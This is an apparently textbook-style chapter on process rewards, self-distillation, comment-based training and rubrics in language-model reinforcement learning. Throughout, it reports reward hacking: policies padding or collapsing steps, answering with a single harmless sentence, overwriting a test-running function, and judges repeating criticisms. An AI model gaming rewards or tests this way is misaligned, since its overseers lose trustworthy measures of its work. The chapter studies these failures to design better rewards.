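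Rahman and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the verdict by $v$, which is 1 only if the response contains exactly one final answer with nothing after it. A response that appends another problem therefore gets zero reward.

Another formula added the share of correct steps. If the reward model approves $k$ of $n$ steps, the reward is

$$r=v\,\Big(0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y\Big).$$

A failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 19, the same failure earns 0.38. The gain is small compared with the 0.6 for a correct answer, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose every solution in a group fails, and half earn 0.30 while the other half earn 0.38. The first half get an advantage of −1 and the second half +1, the same as if half the solutions were completely wrong and half completely right.

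The policy did learn to add steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 updates, but used 39 steps after 270 updates because it spelled out simple additions. This formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four formulas that used the full reward model with its format checks.

A third formula counted a step only when its mark agreed with the final verdict. It credited the policy for steps marked correct in a successful solution and penalised it only for steps marked incorrect in a failed one, so good steps in a failed solution were not punished. But as solutions grew longer, the reward model missed more errors and marked few steps as incorrect. A failed 40-step solution with one marked error receives only a small penalty, for that one step. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy kept making its solutions longer.

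The remaining formula had the opposite effect. Each of a solution's $n$ steps earned

$$r_k=\frac{c_k}{n},$$

where $c_k$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. Training subtracted the mean reward of all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation, and gave each token the total for its own step and all later ones. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as ten. The single step earns 1 and each of the ten earns 0.1, so the mean over all 11 steps is 0.18. The single-step solution gets an advantage of +3.16. The ten-step solution gets −3.16 at its first step and −0.32 at its last, even though every step is right. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step.

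These exploits depend on the formula, and step-by-step checking can still improve a model. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems that have known answers and were not used in training.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.7% |
| Known final answers | 38.0% |
| Verdict of a model that judges only the answer | 33.5% |
| Verdict of a model that judges each step | 34.0% |
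| Verdict of a model that explains its judgement of each step | 41.1% |
| The same, with credit only for steps that agree with the verdict | 44.0% |

In the three rows that use only a verdict, the policy gets one number per solution, so the reward density is the same. Judging each step made almost no difference unless the reward model also explained its judgements. Giving steps separate credit added another three points, but that gain may be due to chance, since two of the three test sets contain only 30 problems each.

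### High scores for wrong solutions

A reward model can pass many checks on finished solutions and still fail during training. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families in three increasingly demanding ways.

They first reworded solutions or changed their length without changing the reasoning. This lowered the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so style seemed to have little effect. When they inserted a false assumption, Qwen's average score fell by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Replacing the question with an unrelated one, which should make any solution worthless, lowered the average by only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork.

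Next, they used the reward models' internal calculations to search for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. They found the string using eight solutions and tested it on eight others.

| Reward model | Average score before | Average score with the added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
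| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The successful strings were mostly formatting and mathematical connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model was much harder to fool, and the attack failed on Qwen.

In the last test, Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero.

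Qwen had resisted the token attack, but the policy found a simpler exploit. It responded to every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers used the lowest step score as Qwen's reward:

$$R=\min_t r_t.$$

When a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores, adding a step can never raise it, and a step that attempts some mathematics might lower it. The safest way for a model to get a high score is therefore to write a single harmless sentence.

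The policy trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the reward came from style, the researchers reworded solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but this doesn't show better reasoning, because almost all the answers in training were still wrong. Skywork's sensitivity to style became clear only after training, since rewording had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions in the earlier check.

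This was a severe test because the policy was small and the problems were so hard that it had few correct solutions to learn from. Rahman and colleagues got real improvements from a larger policy that had already learned from worked solutions and from a reward with format checks. Developers can't assume that a process reward will fail, but they need to test it by training a policy on it.

### Editing film trailers

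Process rewards can also apply to actions, such as searching for a file or using a tool. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and held out the 81 tasks from six of the films for evaluation. The tasks were choosing, ordering and trimming shots, and finishing the sound and transitions.

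Every attempt got an outcome score for the finished work. In two of the versions the researchers compared, Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged each turn, which could include several tool calls. It gave +1 for useful progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for a clear error, and the researchers averaged three such judgements. The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}.$$

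The outcome part was the same for every turn in an attempt. The process part compared a turn's score with the scores at the same point in other attempts at the task. One version kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, then reduced it to zero by update 30.

| Training | Choosing | Ordering | Trimming | Sound and transitions | All tasks | Attempts cut off |
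|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Constant process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Fading process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

When the process reward had a constant weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The model looked at more of the footage, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often, all sensible habits for an editor. But it made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone, and often reached its limit before delivering anything.

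The judge's rules may explain this. Inspecting another shot could earn +1 if it revealed something useful, while saving a valid file earned nothing by itself, so the process reward gave the model more reason to keep investigating than to finish. This is a target shift because the model got better at what the judge rewarded and worse at completing most of the tasks.

Fading out the process reward kept much of the early benefit. On the three shorter kinds of task, the average score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. Only the score for ordering shots improved, while the scores for choosing and trimming were slightly lower. The clear gain was in sound and transitions, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293.

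Those tasks took more than 60 turns on average under the outcome reward, and good and bad decisions were more evenly mixed. Before training, the judge rated 17% of their turns positive and 36% negative, while on the other tasks positive turns far outnumbered negative ones. An outcome reward treats every turn in an attempt alike, so it gives little guidance when many are good and many are bad. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why process rewards helped most on these tasks.

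The evidence for that gain is limited. The researchers trained each version only once, and they chose when to fade the reward after seeing the version with a constant reward deteriorate. No people compared the finished trailers. Only AI judges scored the sound and transitions, and they came from the same Gemini family as the judge that supplied the process reward.

Zhao and colleagues also tried an even denser signal, training the model to match a teacher's probabilities at every token, but the teacher's guidance was unsuitable and the model did not improve. The teacher was a copy of the original model that was given extra information. When the teacher was given the reference answer, the trained model's overall score was 0.277, close to the untrained model's 0.284. When the teacher was given a suggestion for the next turn instead, the score fell to 0.044.

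### Partial credit for passing tests

In programming, partial credit can also make a reward less sparse. In an appendix to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared a reward for passing every test with one proportional to the number of tests passed. The feedback came from software tests, not people, and the model still received one reward per answer, but with partial credit that reward better reflected how close a failed program came to passing.

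The model could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. With partial credit, it began cheating regularly slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant. It took longer to go from its first cheat to cheating regularly, because its first 50 cheats had a smaller advantage over the other answers. It did not take longer to discover the cheat.

GRPO's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one of four programs cheats and earns the full reward of 1, while the others pass 80%, 40% and none of the tests. With the all-or-nothing reward, the other three earn zero and the cheating program's advantage is 1.73. With partial credit, they earn 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and its advantage falls to 1.17, but it still scores highest, so training continues to favour it. By the end of training, cheating was about equally common under both rewards, and the model trained with partial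 credit was only slightly better at writing correct programs.

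## Training on written comments

Developers can turn ratings, error marks and step scores directly into rewards, but a written comment needs interpreting before it can change the model. The model must also learn to answer well without the comment, because users want a good answer the first time.

### Three routes from a comment to a changed model

The answer about the 9:40 train gave the arrival time as 12:05, and an annotator commented: "The train arrives at 12:15, so you would be late. Look for an earlier one."

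One method is to train the model on its own revised answers. After reading the comment, the model writes that the train arrives at 12:15 and that the walk makes the traveller five minutes late. Developers then remove the comment from the prompt and train the model to give the revised answer to the original question.

*Self-distillation* skips the rewriting and uses the same model in two roles. The *teacher* gets the question and the comment, while the *student* gets only the question. Both assign a probability to each token of the original answer. Suppose that after "12:" the student gives "05" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03. The log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is ln(0.03/0.6) = −3.0, so training makes "05" less likely. If the student gives "15" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the log-ratio is +1.1 and training makes "15" more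 likely. The first sum was right, so the probabilities of its tokens barely change. But the words "in time for the meeting" become less likely, because they contradict the comment.

The remaining method turns the comment into a reward. A judge can use the comment to give "12:05" a score of −1, which training then treats like any other marked error. Developers can also use comments to train the judge, or to train a reward model on annotators' written justifications. Suppose a judge chooses the rival answer because it is "friendlier". It made the right choice for the wrong reason, so developers can give it a smaller reward than a judge that identifies the arrival time as the error.

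### Imitating revised answers

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on revisions. The critiques came from a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, standing in for a human critic. The learner wrote an answer, read the critique and wrote a revision $y_1$. Training then followed the gradient

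$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)\big],\qquad A(y_1)=R(x,y_1)-\bar R_0,$$

where $x$ is the original prompt without the critique, $R$ is the score and $\bar R_0$ is the average score of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts is correct, $\bar R_0$ is 0.25, so a correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO would instead subtract the average score of the revisions. If all four revisions were correct, every advantage would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that had worked perfectly.

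Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The table compares both methods with GRPO, with and without critiques during training. No model was given a critique at test time.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
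| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In most of these tests, showing the model critiques during GRPO did little to improve its first answers, but it learned to use a critique when it had one. A third kind of puzzle was an exception: accuracy was 12.5% under plain GRPO and 95.0% with critiques in the conversation.

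The puzzles and mathematics problems have checkable answers, so those gains are real improvements in accuracy. The evidence on writing is weaker because language models did the scoring. The model was trained only on stories, and its score rose by 4.6 points on LitBench but by just 1 point on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing.

The content of the critiques mattered. Imitating revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the benefit may have come from the critic's greater ability to produce correct answers.

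### Learning from a better-informed copy

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used the teacher-and-student method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. For programming problems, their feedback was program output, such as an error message giving the line where the code had divided by zero, rather than comments written by people. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher also saw that solution.

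The student first writes an answer $y$, and training then minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $f$ is the feedback. The second distribution is the teacher's, and it stays fixed during each update so that the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse. In one example, the model wrote code to list the numbers from 1 to $n$ and then received the comment "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly at the end of the range, where the code needed to change.

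The main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO and with imitating the teacher's successful answers. They also ran four tests of other abilities, including instruction following and creative writing.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Programming | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 42.7% | 41.4 |
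| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8% | 42.4 |

Self-distillation gave the largest gain in programming and the smallest loss elsewhere. It still made the model slightly worse at tasks the feedback didn't cover, with the creative writing score falling from 13.7 to 11.1. The tests that supplied feedback were a random half of those used for evaluation, so the programming score is not fully independent of training.

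One comparison separates the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of denser rewards. Hübotter and colleagues averaged the log-ratios over all the tokens in an answer, so that each answer got one number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the extra information helped even without denser rewards. Using a separate value for each token improved the result further.

Much of that information came from the model's own solutions. In shorter training runs, the model reached 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with its successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The method also needs a model that can understand feedback. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

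In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested feedback closer to a written comment. A separate language model criticised each step of the student's reasoning, and the teacher saw that critique. The resulting model scored 5.27 percentage points higher than one whose teacher saw a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than one trained with GRPO. The critique mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning failed.

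### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved that a step towards copying a better teacher can lower the student's reward. Their proof uses a choice among three answers: excellent (reward 1), mediocre (0.5) and bad (0). The table shows such a case with invented probabilities.

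| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.350 |
| Teacher | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.525 |
| Student after a step of self-distillation | 7.1% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 0.334 |
| Student after a step of the proposed method | 9.5% | 54.5% | 36.0% | 0.368 |

For each answer, an idealised step of Hübotter and colleagues' objective divides the teacher's probability by the student's, raises the ratio to a power (here 0.1), and multiplies the student's probability by the result. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The student gives the mediocre answer twelve times the teacher's probability, so that answer's probability falls sharply. The excellent answer's probability grows by a large proportion but from a tiny base, and much of the probability the mediocre answer loses goes to the bad answer. With a fixed teacher, enough steps would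 still bring the student up to the teacher's 0.525. But in self-distillation the teacher is often an updated copy of the student, so a worse student can produce a worse teacher.

The proposed method, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_t\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s_t)\,\log\pi(a\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token. To a first approximation, a small step mixes the two sets of probabilities. If the teacher is better on average, the mixture is better than the student too. The method adapts DAgger, an older technique in which an expert shows a learner what to do in the situations the learner gets itself into.

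Agrawal and colleagues identified a second weakness, which concerns early decisions. Suppose the student can solve a problem by two methods, both acceptable to the teacher, but often makes mistakes with one. Comparing the teacher and student token by token corrects those mistakes without making the student less likely to choose the error-prone method. DistIL therefore also penalises each token for the disagreement between teacher and student that follows it.

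In their experiments, the feedback was the model's own correct answers for science questions, program output for code and known solutions for mathematics.

| Test | GRPO | Self-distillation | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 49.6% | 55.3% |

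GRPO left the model's AIME 2025 score at 50.3%, the same as before training, because every attempt at the very hard training problems failed and all the advantages were zero. DistIL's lead over self-distillation is modest in programming. The mathematics results also use each method's best-scoring checkpoint on the test, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice.

### A target without a score

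Self-distillation doesn't use a separate reward model, but it still trains a model to match a target, which is the behaviour of a model that has seen the feedback. Some of that behaviour makes sense only for a model with the extra information. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model 100 mathematics problems, with and without worked solutions. The model used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" about 182 times per answer without a solution, but only about 9 times with a full one.

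Kim and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written without seeing solutions, and another on 800 correct answers it had written with solutions in view. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems fell from 54.8% to 51.0% for the first copy and to 20.2% for the second. The second copy had learned to write confidently even without the solutions that had justified that confidence. Self-distillation from full solutions caused the same kind of damage and reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%.

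The student becomes more like the teacher and worse at solving new problems, which is target shift without an explicit score. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, attributes this to leakage, in which the student learns shortcuts that depend on information it won't have later. Comments can leak answers too. A teacher that has read the comment "The train arrives at 12:15" can write the right time without doing the sum, and a student that copies it may learn to state arrival times without working them out. A comment such as "Check the second sum" would give away less.

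Short, confident answers can also be accurate. Hübotter and colleagues' method made answers to science questions less than a third as long and usually more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that confidence helps when the test resembles the training problems, and that expressing doubt matters more when problems are unfamiliar. Developers therefore need to test the model on new kinds of problems.

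Agreement between teacher and student can be misleading. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a teacher that saw successful attempts. The teacher did better than the student, but the student's gains didn't last. The student fell into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question. Comparing it with the teacher then gave almost no useful information. A teacher that changed more slowly than the student made training more stable and eventually improved the model.

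### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Comments can also improve the judge that supplies the reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied judges that criticise two answers and then choose one. Developers usually reward such a judge for choosing the answer that people preferred. But with only two options, it can often be right by luck or for a bad reason. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for one smaller judge.

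Wang and colleagues therefore compared each critique with one written by a person. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the main points from both and counted how many matched. *Precision* is the share of the judge's points that match, and *recall* is the share of the person's points that the judge found. Their combination is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

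A wrong choice scored 0 and a correct one scored 1, plus a bonus if $F_1$ was above 0.5. In the train example, suppose the person made two points: the arrival time is wrong, and the traveller would be late. A judge that mentions only the arrival time has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.67, so it gets the bonus. A judge that complains only about the tone gets no bonus, even if it chooses the right answer.

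People had written critiques for about 36,000 of the 164,000 training comparisons. For the rest, an additional reward model predicted the reward, and Wang and colleagues kept updating it as the judge changed. Across seven benchmarks, the judge's average accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for a judge trained without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven listed scores.)

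The gain carried over to a policy trained with the judge. Four other AI models, but no people, compared this policy's answers with those of a policy trained with the ordinary judge. The models preferred this policy's answers 52.3% of the time and the other policy's 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. This policy's answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the preference.

The bonus was still a score that the judge could exploit. When Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall alone, the judge learned to produce a very large number of criticisms, and the training reward rose while accuracy on the benchmarks fell. If the judge lists ten faults in the train answer and two of them match the person's two points, recall is perfect although precision is 0.2. With $F_1$, the same list scores 0.33 and gets no bonus.

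After longer training, the judge also learned to inflate $F_1$ by repeating identical criticisms. For example, a critique with four points, one of which matches, might have an $F_1$ of 0.33. If the judge adds five copies of the matching point and GPT-5 mini counts them all, precision rises from 0.25 to 0.67 and $F_1$ to 0.57, which earns the bonus. Critiques became extremely long, and the judge's choices got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

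### Learning from users' replies

Users often comment on answers without being asked, by complaining, rephrasing the request or asking for something that was missing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such replies could improve a model, using real conversations from the LMSYS and WildChat collections. They had GPT-4o mini find complaints and write new answers to the original requests, with or without the complaint as input. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

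GPT-4o mini wrote both sets of answers, so the comparison shows what the complaints added. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both benchmarks.

| Model and conversations | MT-Bench: from scratch → with complaint | WildBench: from scratch → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
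| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench and lowered them in all four on WildBench. After training with complaints, Vicuna scored below its original 26.0 on WildBench.

One likely reason is that the revised answer responds to something the user hadn't yet said. If someone asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis, the revised answer to the first request includes the label. A model trained on many such pairs learns to guess at unstated wishes. That can help with a vague request, but Liu and colleagues suggest it may make the model follow a detailed one less closely. A reward model given only the original LMSYS requests scored the revised answer higher in 19% of cases, compared with 48% when it was also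 given the user's complaint.

The complaints were also hard to identify. In a set of fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o mini missed nearly two-thirds of the replies that were feedback, and about four in ten of the replies it labelled as feedback were not.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) got more consistent results with self-distillation. Their teacher was given the user's next message, which nobody had to label as praise or complaint. If the message was unrelated to the answer, the teacher's probabilities hardly changed, so the student learned little from it. After training on 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback, Qwen3-8B improved on all five main benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the model's score on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and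 coding, fell by 0.6 points.

This method relies entirely on the model's interpretation of the reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio between teacher and student equals the user's hidden reward, apart from a normalising term. Training on this ratio therefore still raises a score, and that score reflects what pleased the user, which may not be true or safe. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised models for complying with harmful requests. A traveller correctly told that they will be late might reply, "Don't be so negative, I'm sure I'll make it." A teacher that treats this reply as guidance will make the student more likely to give false reassurance.

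Such changes can happen quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, it beat its original version more than 85% of the time. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, and suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets replies.

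## Training on rubrics

A written comment applies to one answer, while a rubric applies to every answer the policy writes to a prompt, so the rubric's author can influence dozens of rewards without reading any of the answers. Detailed feedback therefore takes much less human effort, but the policy also gets dozens of chances to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

### From criteria to a reward

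Some developers use the same principles for every prompt. Shan and Shao give the example of Constitutional AI, a 2022 method whose principles include helpfulness and honesty. Others write a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tried both and found that separate rubrics worked better. They think generic criteria, such as conciseness, miss what a particular question requires.

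Usually, an expert or a strong model writes a rubric once, before training, and a cheaper model then uses it to judge every answer. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write the rubrics and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers.

One of their questions is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the answer is ethanol. The rubric labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and each label has a fixed weight. The table shows one criterion of each kind and how a judge might mark three invented answers.

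| Criterion | Weight | "Ethanol, because it is polar like boric acid and benzene is not" | "Ethanol" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names ethanol (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compares the chemicals' properties (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives further examples (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not treat boric acid as an ionic compound (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.66** | **0.31** |

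As in the train example, the reward is the combined weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The fullest answer gets a reward of 2.6/2.9.

A blank answer earns 0.31 because it avoids the pitfall. This is harmless under GRPO, because points that every answer to a prompt earns cancel out. Partial credit for a wrong answer is more worrying. An answer that names benzene but meets the other three criteria gets 0.66, the same as the correct answer "Ethanol". One possible remedy is gated criteria, which withhold the other points until an answer meets the essential ones.

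Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the fixed weights, perhaps because the judge could weigh each fault in context. But with this method, developers can't see exactly how the judge reached a score.

### Experts and models as authors

Careful rubric-writing takes a lot of expert time. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write rubrics for 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar work, with 10 to 40 criteria each. Before writing any criteria, each expert read several models' answers and restated what the user wanted and why. If someone writes a fluent Spanish summary of an economics article and asks for help with their Spanish, a rubric based only on the literal request might reward a list of beginners' vocabulary,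 even though the user is already fluent. A second expert reviewed every rubric.

The authors also tested each criterion on a judge. They graded a sample answer by hand and checked that the judge agreed. Then they edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The author fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words.

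Models write rubrics much faster than people do, but they need information about what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues gave them a reference answer. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, 2025) showed a large model several answers of varying quality and had it list the ways an answer could fail. The resulting checklists were better than those the model wrote from the request alone. On one benchmark, a policy trained on them met every constraint in a request 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a policy trained on the request-only checklists. Mei, Gu and colleagues (*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) had a model search for relevant facts and common mistakes before writing a rubric.

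These methods can still produce bad criteria. The boric acid question is also about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the rubric awards points for explaining what immulcifiers do. The question's reference answer is a single sentence stating that ethanol is the better solvent, so most of the criteria must have come from the question and from what the model had learned about good answers.

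Mei and colleagues found a more dangerous error in a rubric written by an 8-billion-parameter model. A neurologist had asked about preventing strokes in a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The rubric rewarded answers that recommended overlapping warfarin with newer anticoagulants, although standard practice is to switch directly from one to the other. After a round of training, the model wrote a rubric without this error.

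However, further rounds of training can do harm. In a stress test, a 30-billion-parameter model kept writing the rubrics for its own next round. Between the second and fourth rounds, its average reward rose from 0.38 to 0.66 while its average score on three search benchmarks fell from 51.3 to 22.7. A warning appeared in the third round, when the share of answers with rewards of zero or almost 1 jumped from 5% to 20%, although the benchmark scores had barely changed.

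It isn't clear how much better expert rubrics are than machine-written ones. Mehta and colleagues cite a comparison in which, with the same judge, accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher using human-written rubrics than machine-written ones. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained models on both kinds, physicians' rubrics did no better than machine-written ones based on reference answers. The two comparisons measure different things, and the reference answers may have supplied much of the expertise that machine-written rubrics otherwise lack.

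### Evidence that rubrics improve models

Gunjal and colleagues made that comparison on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Each copy received one score per answer, so reward density was the same and only the judge's information differed.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
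|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each improved the result by about eight points, and combining them added another four. Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell approved medical answers from versions the researchers had deliberately made worse, and small judges benefited most.

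HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics has practised for that kind of test. GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. Models trained on science rubrics were up to 7% more accurate on GPQA, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that saw only the question and answer. They were only slightly more accurate than models trained with a judge that also had a reference answer.

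Viswanathan and colleagues tested checklists on a different task, following detailed instructions. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. A larger Qwen model scored both answers on every checklist item, with help from a program for requirements that code could check exactly, such as including a certain word. The researchers then trained the policy to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average score. For comparison, they had two leading reward models and the same larger Qwen model, without a checklist, choose the better answer.

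| Who chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

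Only the checklists improved all five scores. The IFEval column uses that benchmark's more lenient marking, and the score barely moved under strict marking. The checklists did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether an answer meets stated requirements. Skywork did better on the other two, which use more general requests, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

The last two rows isolate the effect of the checklist, because the same model did the judging in both. Without a checklist, it gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and to a garbled mixture of languages. When the checklist asked whether the translation was accurate and complete, its average scores were 95 for the correct translation and 0 for the garbled one.

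The policy also exploited an early version of the checklists. It sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, which apparently satisfied many of the items. Viswanathan and colleagues discovered this gap only by training on the checklists. They then added a criterion with the maximum weight to every list, requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone and without irrelevant material.

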